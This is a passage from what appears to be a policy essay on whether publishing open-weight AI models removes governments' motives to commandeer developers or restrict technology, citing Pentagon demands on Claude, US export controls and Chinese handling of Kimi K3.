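The comparison suggests that the effect of publishing depends on whether a government wants to use a technology or keep it from others. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, and open weights would have given it nearly everything it demanded. This is the best recent evidence that publishing can remove a motive for commandeering a developer. The Commerce Department and the NSA wanted to keep technology from foreigners, and they succeeded for a while because the companies controlled access. Publishing in advance would have prevented that.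 But these officials had intervened over models far less widely available than downloadable ones, so they would probably have tried harder to stop an open release they knew was coming.

There is little evidence on whether publication comes before the state acts. Beijing let Moonshot release Kimi K3, but a government that wants Chinese models to spread would have done so anyway. China's registration system and the reported travel limits suggest that a state can willingly allow the release of models and still see value in monitoring the next ones and the people who make them.

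In June 2026, officials restricted American closed models even though open Chinese models were only months behind. If the threat of an equivalent release abroad stopped governments from acting, officials should have seen little point in restricting them. They apparently thought even so short a lead was worth protecting, at least when doing so took only a letter to one company and a request to another.
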